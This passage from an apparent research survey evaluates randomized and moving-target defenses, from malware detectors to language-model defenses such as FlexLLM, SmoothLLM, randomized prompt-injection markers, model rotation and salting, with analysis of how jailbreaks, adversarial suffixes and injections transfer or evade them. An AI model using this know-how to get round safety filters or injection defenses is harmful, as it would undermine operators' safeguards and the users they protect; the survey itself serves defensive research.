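The black-box query attack evaded most of the defenses with fewer than 100 queries per file on the Android collections and fewer than 150 on SLEIPNIR. A budget of 1,000 queries is too large to interrupt such a short attack, unless other users' queries happen to use it up. A smaller budget would require training new models more often, and the replacements might share the old weaknesses. Some attacks on Morphence succeeded even after the budget had run out.

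Outsiders could also often tell how a defense was switching. Rashid and Such distinguished StratDef, which was random, and Morphence, which changed from time to time, from detectors whose answers practically never changed. They could identify StratDef even though its verdicts varied by an average of only 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR. They also estimated that the query budget of the Morphence system they tested was at most about 1,000.

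Kerckhoffs's principle says that a defense should not get weaker when the attacker learns how it works. StratDef loses little if the attacker knows that it picks models at random. Morphence depends more on secrecy, because an attacker who knows the budget also knows how long what they know about the current models will stay valid.

### Recommendations for better designs

Rashid and Such advise designers to make sure that a switching defense changes its answers in use, since several they tested hardly did. The pool of models should mix different families, such as random forests and support vector machines, instead of variants of one neural network. Switches should depend on time or chance, because an attacker can work around a trigger that depends only on users' queries. Designers should also assume that attackers will learn settings such as the query budget.

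Finally, Rashid and Such recommend combining switching with a way to detect attacks. None of the four defenses can detect that someone is sending one slightly altered file after another. A monitor that compares queries over time might, and the operator could then change the models or the odds of using each one. They did not build a defense that follows all their recommendations, so the combined effect is unknown.

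Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested another way to notice attacks. They left half the features out of the deployed classifier so that probing could not reveal that those features matter. About 99% of attacks still succeeded. But on a collection of phishing websites, models trained on different features disagreed about 56% of the successful attacks, up from 19%, which makes those attacks easier to detect. Leaving out the features also lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4%.

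### Spam filters and intrusion detectors

Earlier work on spam and network intrusions found larger benefits from randomness, but against simpler attackers. Yang and Chen started with a random forest that detected spam and found that 9 of its 57 features appeared in at least 80% of the trees, so an attacker who changed those 9 could mislead most of the trees. They trained a new forest that relied less on vulnerable features and sorted its trees into groups that had little in common with each other. For each email, the filter drew a few trees at random from every group.

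When attackers could change up to four features of an email, their success rate fell from 64% against the original forest to 35% against the new one. With up to three changes to network traffic, it fell from 95% to 55%. The new forest detected ordinary spam and intrusions about as well as the original.

Part of this improvement came from the training rather than the random draws. A version that used all the retrained trees every time was the second-best defense in most of Yang and Chen's tests. When attackers could change any number of features, the random version was clearly better on spam, but the two were about equal on network traffic. The traffic data has only 14 features, so the groups of trees overlapped heavily. The simulated attackers used the same simple strategy against every defense and did not adjust for randomness.

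Sethi and colleagues tested an attacker who adjusted to the randomness. Their defender trained many models, each on a different subset of the features, and used their vote to set the probability of accepting an input. If 80% of the models classified an input as legitimate, the defender accepted it 80% of the time. Across five datasets, this misled a naive attacker and lowered the attacker's success rate by 22.9% on average. An attacker who allowed for the randomness raised the rate by 16.7%, leaving it 5.1% from the rate against a fixed version of the defense. This second attacker needed more queries, which was the only protection left.

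### Which findings carry over to language models

The results on diversity and on equal odds should carry over to chatbots, because they don't depend on the type of input. But diversity may be harder to achieve with chatbots, because the leading language models are all large neural networks that learned from similar text, whereas a malware detector can combine neural networks with decision trees. Separate evidence is needed on how often jailbreaks transfer between language models.

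An operator who runs several safety filters and blocks a request if any of them flags it is using the equivalent of veto voting. The malware results suggest that this would resist attacks about as well as choosing one of the filters at random, but would block more harmless requests.

The low evasion rates depend more on the limits on how attackers could change their inputs. Black-box transfer attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average on SLEIPNIR, where attackers could add features but not remove them, and at least 50% of the time on the Android collections, where attackers could do both. The Android results are probably the better guide to attacks on chatbots, because a person can reword a request in many ways without changing its meaning.

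Attackers also had trouble reusing their work. When Rashid and Such applied the same set of changes to many malicious programs, the average evasion rate was 20% on DREBIN, 4.7% on SLEIPNIR and 3.3% on AndroZoo. Programs differ in which changes they can take without breaking. A chatbot operator can't count on each forbidden question needing a new jailbreak, because the same wording can accompany almost any request.

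The number of queries doesn't carry over to language models either. Switching a yes-or-no feature can change a detector's output a lot, which helps explain why 100 queries were often enough. A query budget for a language model would have to be based on tests of language models.

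## Random decoding settings and prompts in language models

An operator can randomize a language model without training a new one, by varying which model's answer the user sees, the decoding settings, or the text around the user's request. Researchers at Michigan State University proposed two early methods of this kind. Others have since randomized the request itself.

### Choosing among eight chatbots' answers

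Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, presented what they call the first moving target defense for language models. Their system sends every query to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and several versions of Llama 2, and scores each answer:

score = quality − α × toxicity.

A service called Perspective rates the toxicity, and α sets how much that rating counts. Quality is low if the answer is a refusal or doesn't fit the question. The system then picks at random among the answers that score above a threshold.

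The test used four attack inputs. The most effective one drew harmful answers from three of the eight chatbots (37.5%), and the system reduced this to 0%. The system also reduced refusals to 0%, from as high as 50% on two of the inputs.

The 0% result came from the filter, not the random choice. Once the filter has removed every harmful answer, any way of choosing among the rest gives 0%. On the most effective input, three chatbots gave harmful answers, one refused and four gave harmless answers, so a random choice among all eight would have been harmful 37.5% of the time. Throwing out refusals also makes the system depend heavily on the filter. If the filter had removed the refusal but missed the harmful answers, the random choice would have been harmful three times in seven, or 43%. Four inputs are too few to show how often the filter would miss harmful answers.

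### How FlexLLM sets up its random draws

In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) designed a cheaper defense for companies that rent a model and can change only its decoding settings and system prompt. Earlier research had found that some decoding settings weaken a model's safeguards. Chen and colleagues reasoned that each model must also have safer settings, and that switching among them would keep attackers from relying on any one.

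The method has five steps:

1. The operator lists combinations of temperature (0.1 to 1), top_p (0.7 to 1), top_k (10 to 500) and maximum reply length (50 to 1,000 tokens), nearly 4,000 in all.
2. The operator tries each combination on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection, and records which replies contain "I'm sorry".
3. Each combination gets a weight that depends on how many refusals it produced. The operator then adds similar combinations by slightly varying the existing ones at random.
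4. ChatGPT rephrases a one-sentence system prompt that asks the model to be helpful, respectful and honest. The operator tests each version on AdvBench and keeps the ones that resist best.
5. For each user request, the system draws one combination according to the weights, along with a system prompt from the pool.

The rationale for changing these settings is that many jailbreaks make an agreeable opening word very likely, and a higher temperature, top_p or top_k gives other words a better chance. But when a refusal is the most likely opening, the same change makes an agreeable one more likely.

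The weights in the published algorithm also seem to run the wrong way. A combination that produced f refusals gets

weight = 1/(f + 1),

so one that refused 49 harmful requests is a fiftieth as likely to come up as one that refused none. The paper's text likewise describes making these combinations less likely, although the stated purpose of the defense is to produce refusals. Chen (2025), in *Security Enhancements for LLM-Based Chatbots*, a dissertation, prints the same formula. Either the program did something different from the formula, or FlexLLM favored the less cautious settings.

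### Results on five small models

Chen and colleagues tested FlexLLM on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each, which is very small for a commercial chatbot. The attack inputs came from four published jailbreak methods. For three of the methods, the inputs covered the same 50 harmful queries from AdvBench, which was also used to choose the settings. The attacker in their threat model prepares inputs on a substitute model and never queries the target, so these tests can't show whether randomization hinders an attacker who probes the target.

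FlexLLM cut the average attack success rate on Dolphin, the weakest model, from 33% without a defense to 15%. The best of six rival defenses cut it to 23%. The other four models had little room for improvement, since their averages were already at 9% or below. The clearest result therefore comes from Dolphin, an "uncensored" model that had few safeguards to begin with. On Vicuna, two of the rivals did slightly better than FlexLLM.

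The paper also highlights a reduction in attack success from 74% to 0%. The 74% is the success rate of one attack on Dolphin under a rival defense, which had made the model more vulnerable. With no defense, the same attack succeeded 10% of the time.

Even the fall from 33% to 15% overstates what random settings achieved. The 33% matches the paper's results for attackers who also choose the decoding settings that suit them best. Ordinary attacks succeeded against undefended Dolphin 20% of the time on average. An operator can prevent attackers from choosing the settings by fixing them, so the fairer comparison is between 20% with fixed settings and 15% with FlexLLM. Judging by the reported rates, each average covers about 200 attempts, so the difference of 11 successes could easily be due to chance.

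### Movement or selection

Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see which ones matter. One simplified version drew random decoding settings on every run, and the other kept one setting throughout. On the most successful attack against Dolphin, random settings gave a success rate of 66% and the fixed setting 64%, compared with 32% for the full method. Averaged over the four attacks, the results were:

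| Model | No defense | One fixed setting | Random settings | Full FlexLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.5% | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 8.5% | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Guanaco | 0% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Falcon | 0% | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

(For Falcon, the paper's main results give FlexLLM 0%.)

Random settings did clearly better than a fixed one only on Falcon. Randomizing the settings therefore contributed little by itself, and the full method's advantage probably comes from selecting good settings, good prompts or both.

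A firmer conclusion is hard to reach because neither the paper nor the dissertation states which system prompts the two simplified versions used, or how the researchers chose the fixed setting. Something else must have differed too, because both simplified versions did worse than no defense on four of the five models. Chen and colleagues also built versions that varied only the settings or only the prompts, but they reported just the speed and fluency of those versions. If the program followed the printed weights, the gain is unlikely to have come from the selected settings, which leaves the prompts. The missing test is a deterministic version of FlexLLM that keeps the best setting and the best prompt fixed.

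The dissertation also tests an attacker who adapts, but only to the phrase matching in step 2. After Chen extended the list of refusal phrases, the success rates of two attack methods on Llama 2 fell from 43% and 65% to 0%. Nobody tested an attacker who resends the same input to get a new draw. If each draw independently has the 32% chance of success found on Dolphin, at least one of five tries would succeed 85% of the time.

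Several of the newest commercial models ignore or reject changes to the decoding settings, so companies that rent them can now use only the half of FlexLLM that varies the system prompt.

### Testing safety with more than one sample

Repeated sampling raises the chance of an unsafe answer, so evaluators who check only one reply can misjudge a model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often the verdict on a prompt flipped between refusal and compliance when only the random seed changed. The average flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0, so the lower setting made refusals more consistent but not fully repeatable.

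One sample per prompt misclassified 7.6% of the prompts. Agreement reached 95% with three samples per prompt and 98% with ten or more. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt for comparing models and at least ten before deciding to deploy one.

Ten samples can show what a model usually does, but an attacker needs only one unsafe answer. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt once in 100 tries, ten samples have a 90% chance of missing it, and a tester would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. FlexLLM's success rates don't distinguish inputs that always work from inputs that work only occasionally.

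### Voting over altered copies of a request

Some defenses randomize the user's request and combine several answers. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known one in *SmoothLLM*. They studied jailbreaks that end in an adversarial suffix, a machine-generated string of characters. Changing 10% of the characters in the suffix, by inserting new ones or overwriting a continuous stretch, cut the attack success rate to below 1%.

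SmoothLLM makes N copies of the request and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge J marks each reply 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't. The system then checks whether

(J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N)/N > γ,

where γ is a threshold such as one half. It returns a randomly chosen reply from the winning side. The wording of the reply is still random, but whether it is harmful depends on the vote.

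A majority vote behaves very differently from a single random draw. The table assumes that each altered copy independently has the same chance of producing a jailbreak. It compares answering one altered copy with taking a majority vote over ten, with new copies made for every try.

| One copy, one try | Vote of ten, one try | One copy, 20 tries | Vote of ten, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 88% | 0.3% |
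| 20% | 0.6% | 99% | 12% |
| 40% | 17% | practically 100% | 97% |
| 60% | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 97% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Voting pushes a request's chance of success toward zero if it was small and toward certainty if it was large. With enough copies, the outcome hardly varies between tries, so an attacker gains little from resending a request that usually fails. The defense uses random changes to find out how the model responds to most versions of the request, and their unpredictability matters less. Lucas and colleagues had likewise found that the protection from randomized smoothing of images came from the vote.

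However, if most of the altered copies produce a jailbreak, SmoothLLM returns a jailbreak. An operator with a completely reliable judge could block every reply the judge flags and would not need a vote.

The method is strongest when small changes reliably break an attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) states the strict version of this assumption. A suffix is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters are changed. Suppose a 100-character suffix stops working once five characters have changed, and each character has a 10% chance of changing. About 98% of the copies would then be harmless, and a vote among ten copies would almost never be wrong. But the definition allows no exceptions, and the measured success rates were low but not always zero. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* develops a probabilistic certificate instead.

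Jailbreaks that rely on the meaning of a request are harder to disrupt by changing characters, because a sentence with a few wrong letters is still understandable. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) finds that character-level changes protect only moderately against such attacks and do too much damage to ordinary performance. The paper instead uses changes that preserve the meaning of the text.

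In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) added noise to a request's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, rather than to its text. The method chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the reply by a vote across ten noisy copies of the request. The model then continues normally from the original request. Limiting the vote to the first 20 tokens saves computation, and it relies on the fact that a reply that opens with a refusal tends to keep refusing. Hase and colleagues report that the method balanced safety and usefulness better than SmoothLLM on two open models. It requires access to the model's internals.

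### Few tests against attackers who know about the vote

An attacker who knows about the vote has to find an input that still works after most of the random changes, much as Athalye and colleagues had to find images that fooled a classifier under almost any noise. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM partly resists two adaptive attacks. Robey and colleagues designed both attacks themselves, and designers have often tested their own defenses too leniently, as the retests of image classifiers showed.

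Several later tests did not include this attacker. Hase and colleagues used a public collection of attack inputs that nobody had adjusted to either defense. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with SmoothLLM and other defenses, partly by applying attacks made for an undefended model to the same model with a defense added. They class SmoothLLM as static despite its random changes, because its rules never adjust to what attackers do.

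*AlcaTRAz* (2026) rewrites each request using a rule meant to be secret from attackers. It distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defense from those who know it is active but don't know the rule. It calls the second case realistic but tests only the first. Fixed attack inputs are the easiest case for a defense that scrambles its input, because they depend on exact wording and their makers had no reason to make them robust to changes in wording.

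### Random markers against prompt injection

Randomness has a clearer purpose in defenses against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model processes. For example, an assistant summarizing an article may follow a command in the article as if the operator had written it. Operators often put markers around outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. If the markers never change, an attacker who learns them can forge one.

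Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, draw a new pair of markers for each request from a list of 84. They assume that an attacker who knows the list and guesses the right pair always succeeds. If there are n pairs, and an attack with a wrong guess still succeeds with average probability p, the chance of success is

1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p.

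With 84 pairs and p at 5%, this gives 6.1%. An infinitely long list would lower it only to 5%. Once the list has a few dozen entries, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from attacks that work without the right guess, so better markers help more than additional ones. For an attacker who doesn't know the list, Wang and colleagues use only the second term. That gives zero for a list with a single pair, so p itself is a more sensible estimate.

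Each of 1,200 attack texts was sent five times to an assistant that summarizes text. Averaged over all attempts, the attack success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3. On Llama 3.3, the share of attack texts that succeeded at least once in five tries could be from 8%, if the same texts succeeded every time, to 41%, if each successful text succeeded only once.

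Wang and colleagues don't report results for a single good pair of markers, so the effect of randomness is again unclear. The choice of words and symbols had a large effect. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, they kept the list of markers and changed only the sentence that explains them to the model. The attack success rate ranged from 21% with the best of five wordings to 95% with the worst. Long markers made of plain symbols and labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while markers made of emoji never got the rate below 10%. Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

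A fixed list also lets an attacker reuse any marker that the model repeats in its reply. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, therefore generate a new pair for every request by hashing the time, a session number and a random number. A choice among 84 pairs has about 6.4 bits of entropy, while each new marker contains a 96-bit code. The design satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the random number stays secret.

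They compared the new markers with the old list on 16 inputs. The table shows the largest changes in attack success on Llama 3.3, and the one check on another model.

| Test | Old list | New markers |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised instruction, Llama 3.3 | 88% | 38% |
| Instruction split into parts, Llama 3.3 | 87% | 13% |
| Disguised instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |

The difference on DeepSeek was not statistically significant.

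Unpredictability probably doesn't explain the improvement on Llama, because the attack texts were fixed, no marker leaked in these tests, and no attacker tried to reuse one. Unlike many markers on the old list, the new ones all have the long, labeled form that Wang and colleagues had found most effective. A test with one such marker held fixed would show how much of the gain comes from its form.

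The benefit for leaks is easier to attribute. One type of attack got the model to reveal markers from the old list in 47% of tries but never revealed a new one. Another, in which the attacker asked for the markers outright, succeeded every time with both old and new markers. But a marker leaked from the new system is useless for the next request, so the attacker can't build on it. Changing keys often has the same advantage against an attacker who learns the key piece by piece. The disguised instruction that still worked 38% of the time is what Evans and colleagues call circumvention, because it gets the model to comply without forging a marker.

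## Swapping model versions when jailbreaks carry over

Random settings and markers leave the model unchanged, so an attack that doesn't depend on them keeps working. An operator can also replace the model, but that helps only if few jailbreaks transfer to the new one.

### Four variants that each fail on one attack in ten

Suppose an operator has four variants of a model, and 10% of a large collection of attacks work on each. For simplicity, a given attack either always works on a given variant or never does. If the variants' weaknesses are independent, an attack has a 0.9^4, or 66%, chance of failing on all four, so 34% of attacks work on at least one variant and 0.1^4, or 0.01%, work on all four. If the variants have identical weaknesses, the same 10% of attacks work on every variant and the rest work on none.

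| Chance that an attack succeeds | Independent weaknesses | Identical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed variant, any number of tries | 10% | 10% |
| Random variant each time, one try | 10% | 10% |
| Random variant each time, five tries | 27% | 10% |
| Random variant each time, unlimited tries | 34% | 10% |
| All four variants must agree to answer | 0.01% | 10% |
| New variant, if the attack worked on the old one | 10% | 100% |

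Random routing gives no protection on the first try. Variety helps an attacker who needs only one success, as it did with the server that moved between operating systems. It helps the operator only if the system requires all four variants to agree, or if the operator withdraws each variant before using the next.

Requiring all four variants to agree also stops an attacker who keeps bringing new attacks. With 20 unrelated attacks, the attacker has an 88% chance of getting at least one past a given variant, but only a 0.2% chance of getting one past all four. But the operator has to run four models for every request, and any of them can refuse a harmless request. If each wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the system refuses 7.8% of them. Veto voting among malware detectors had the same drawback.

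Real models fall between the two columns. If a share p of attacks works on each version, and ρ is the correlation between an attack's success on the old version and its success on the new one, then the share of working attacks that survive the change is

p + ρ(1 − p).

With p at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 means that 55% of working attacks survive.

### What predicts transfer

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Every model received the same 10,329 inputs, which combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests, and gave ten replies to each. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The average of the ten scores is the jailbreak's strength on that model, and the highest score determines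 whether the jailbreak succeeded.

They also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represents most similarly. The similarity of the two models is

(neighbor pairs that appear in both models' lists) / (neighbor pairs that appear in either).

A jailbreak was more likely to work on a second model if it was strong on the first and the two models were similar. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, so an operator could use the similarity measure to keep near-duplicates out of a pool, much as the Lincoln researchers compared the source code of operating systems. A low similarity score would not prove that two models have different weaknesses, because some dissimilar pairs showed strong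 transfer.

The transfer score in this study measures how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another, not the share of jailbreaks that carry over. For each pair of models, the score also averages transfer in both directions, which hides a difference between the directions that other researchers have found.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial suffixes, the machine-generated strings that SmoothLLM tries to disrupt. For each of four small models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. Harmful and harmless requests produce different patterns of activity inside a safety-trained model, and researchers call the average difference between them the refusal direction. The further a suffix moved the model's activity away from that direction,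 the more likely it was to work on requests it wasn't made for. Similarity in meaning between the requests had little effect on whether a suffix transferred.

Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. Llama was the better protected of the two models. Suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama so rarely that the researchers could not determine statistically what caused the transfer. The models have 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the study covers only one type of attack.

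*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern for prompt injections on larger models. On average, 82.5% of the tasks that attackers hijacked on GPT-5 could also be hijacked on the other models, compared with 39.1% of those hijacked on DeepSeek-R1, which was easier to attack. The injections that worked on the strongest model mostly also worked on the weaker ones.

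A pool of models with nested weaknesses like these is no safer than its strongest model. Suppose four models fail on 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of attacks, and any attack that beats a stronger model also beats every weaker one. Random routing then fails on 12.5% of attacks if the attacker tries each one once, and on 20% if the attacker keeps retrying. Requiring all four models to agree lowers the rate to 5%, the same as using the strongest model alone.

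Xu and colleagues measured how well attacks from 13 methods transfer between models. They built the attacks on four source models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and tested them on three others: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Average success rates ranged from 3.7% for the least transferable method to 43% for the most transferable, with a mean of 22% across all 13.

A low success rate on the target model can mean that a method transfers badly or that it was weak to begin with. Xu and colleagues therefore also report a transfer ratio, which is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source. The most transferable method had an average ratio of 0.46, so it lost more than half its effectiveness when the model changed. Four methods had ratios above 0.9, and three of those were above 1, which they attribute to targets with weaker safeguards than the sources.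 All three targets are open models of modest size, so the results are limited evidence about swapping one leading commercial model for another.

### Old jailbreaks on new versions

The early studies of updates tested since-retired OpenAI models. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tried jailbreaks that users had shared online on three versions of GPT-3.5. They worked about equally well on the March and June versions, but most failed on the November version, although three still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The November version even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was placed inside one of the old jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI had targeted those specific prompts.

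*Robustness Over Time* (2023) found that the November version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found the same reversal when users asked for a harmless task, such as translation, on harmful text. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested attacks every two weeks. All but one became less effective against GPT-3.5 over time, with small rises and falls that the researchers attributed to unannounced updates.

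*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) gives the most direct recent evidence on how many attacks still work after a model update. Mitra ran an automated search for jailbreaks against each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026, then tested the jailbreaks found on each generation against the other three. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model rated the reply as both harmful and not a refusal.

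Replayed attacks succeeded between 1.4% and 7.9% of the time. Attacks from the search against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Even if every attack that succeeded on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, only about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 would have still worked after the update.

A new search found new weaknesses in every generation:

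| Success rate of a new search | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21% | 19% | 34% | 12% |
| Cybercrime | 70% | 47% | 83% | 2% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 17% | 80% | 53% |

Gemma 3 was therefore easier to attack than the model it replaced, even though few of the old attacks worked on it. It was also the weakest of the four when Mitra sent harmful requests without any search. Mitra suspects that adding image understanding disturbed the safety training, but can't rule out other changes as the cause.

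Each search took about four hours. An operator who changes models every month would leave such an attacker nearly the whole month to use the results. But each search ran for 200 rounds of 50 attempts, and the operator of a hosted model might notice that many suspicious requests.

Mitra ran only three searches per model, too few for any difference between generations to reach statistical significance. A small model judged the replies, and in a small audit, a larger model confirmed 74% of those it had labeled harmful. An earlier version of the paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which overstated the transfer of harmful answers by a factor of 6 to 16.

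Newer commercial models can be weaker too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the newest model, Claude Fable 5.1, resisted attacks less well than Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 on the tests all three faced. In Xu and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 62% of the time on Qwen3-235B, compared with 35% on the older Qwen2.5-Max. One method that never worked on Qwen2.5-Max worked 95% of the time on Qwen3-235B. An operator who rotates to a new version without testing it may therefore switch to a weaker model.

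### How much retraining changes the weaknesses

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining, which costs far more, teaches it to predict the text in an enormous collection. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested which stage determines a model's weaknesses.

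Chang and colleagues pretrained three models on each of 25 data collections. Models trained on the same collection differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then post-trained two copies of each model, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

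The last column of the table covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on the first model. It shows their success rate on the second model divided by their success rate on the first.

| What differs between two models | Correlation of success rates | Success of the best prompts on the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training order only | 0.984 | 99% |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 93% |
| Pretraining seed and data | 0.779 | 92% |

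Repeating post-training on the same base model left its weaknesses almost unchanged. A new pretraining run made a clear difference, and changing the data as well added little. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data.

That drop is weaker evidence for rotation than it seems, because a template can lose first place and still work. The most effective prompts were only 7% less successful after a completely new pretraining run. An operator who retrained this way would pay for the most expensive stage of training and barely slow an attacker who already had a strong jailbreak.

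Chang and colleagues counted any coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. The same measure inflated transfer in Mitra's data, so fewer truly harmful answers may have carried over. Their models are also tiny compared with commercial ones. Both rounds of post-training used the same examples, so the 0.984 doesn't show what happens when a developer adds new safety data between versions, as commercial developers usually do.

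Each pretraining run also left a recognizable pattern of refusals. Chang and colleagues could identify which of the 75 runs a model came from with 98% accuracy, using its responses to 50 randomly chosen prompts. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, operators should therefore assume that outsiders can find out which base model is answering.

### Salting each deployment

Many companies build their products on the same few models, so one jailbreak can work on all of them. Vörös's *Locking it down* proposes deliberately making each copy different. The idea comes from password storage. Websites scramble the passwords they store, and attackers once prepared huge tables of common passwords and their scrambled versions. Adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling makes such tables useless.

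LLM salting is a short round of extra training that changes how a model refuses. It penalizes the model for using its original refusal direction on harmful requests, while still rewarding it for refusing them. A jailbreak built to suppress the original direction should then fail.

Vörös tested salting on two old open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, using 300 suffix attacks per model that had all worked on the unmodified version. It reduced the attacks' success rate to 2.75% on Llama 2 and 1.35% on Vicuna, while scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. Changing the system prompt, or giving Llama 2 ordinary extra training on the same data, reduced the rate only to between 40% and 60%, so the extra training data alone probably doesn't explain the result.

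Vörös works for Sophos, a security company with a commercial interest in new defenses. The tests favored the method because all the attacks were of one type and built for the unsalted models, with none aimed directly at a salted model. Vörös leaves other types of attack and larger models to future work. Suffixes may also be easier to disrupt than jailbreaks in ordinary language, as with SmoothLLM.

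The tests also don't show that a jailbreak for one salted copy fails on another, which would be needed to protect one customer after an attacker has broken into a different customer's copy. A password salt is a new random value every time, but the training rule Vörös describes moves every copy away from the same refusal direction and contains no value specific to the customer. Two companies that followed it might end up with similar models, as happened when Chang and colleagues repeated post-training. A fair test would salt several copies, build attacks on each and try them on the rest.

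If salted copies turn out to differ, an attacker would have to start over for each deployment. An attacker who cares about only one deployment could still study it.

### Models from different developers

Pools of models from different companies might be more diverse. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested this by replaying attacks from a public contest on 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In the contest, people competed for prizes by trying to talk a payment agent into sending money to recipients that its rules didn't allow.

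At the levels where the rules allowed some recipients and not others, 73 of 2,809 attacks beat at least one model, and only one beat five. Someone who could try every attack on all 14 models would succeed with 2.6% of the attacks, although the average success rate per replay was only 0.18%. As in the four-variant example, a varied pool is vulnerable to more attacks in total, even though each attack works on few of its models.

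These figures probably understate how often attacks transfer. Uchibeke ran each attack once per model in each format, with some randomness in the replies, so an attack that failed on a model might have worked on a second try. The results also depend heavily on a few people's methods, because two of the 790 contest sessions produced half of the forbidden payments.

A fixed rule did better than any choice of model. When a separate program checked each payment against the list of allowed recipients, no forbidden payment went through in 69,297 replays. Uchibeke's company developed the specification for that program, so the company has an interest in the result. The rule works only because a computer can check a recipient against a list, and no such list exists for harmful answers.

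On ordinary tasks, models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of the 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Pools of more accurate models may therefore be less diverse than pools of less accurate ones.

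Models' errors are also correlated in numerical judgments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unknown quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models, compared with 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. Unlike Kim and colleagues, it found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike.

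A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent models. If N models have errors with an average correlation of r, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 models are worth 1.65 independent ones and four are worth 1.44.

These are mistakes about facts and quantities, and two models that misjudge the same quantity may still refuse different requests. The studies give operators reason to doubt that a pool's weaknesses are independent, but only tests with jailbreaks can measure the overlap. Results from those tests vary widely, from the few shared successes in Uchibeke's contest to the 82.5% of GPT-5 hijackings that carried over to other models.

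### Using transfer to detect attacks

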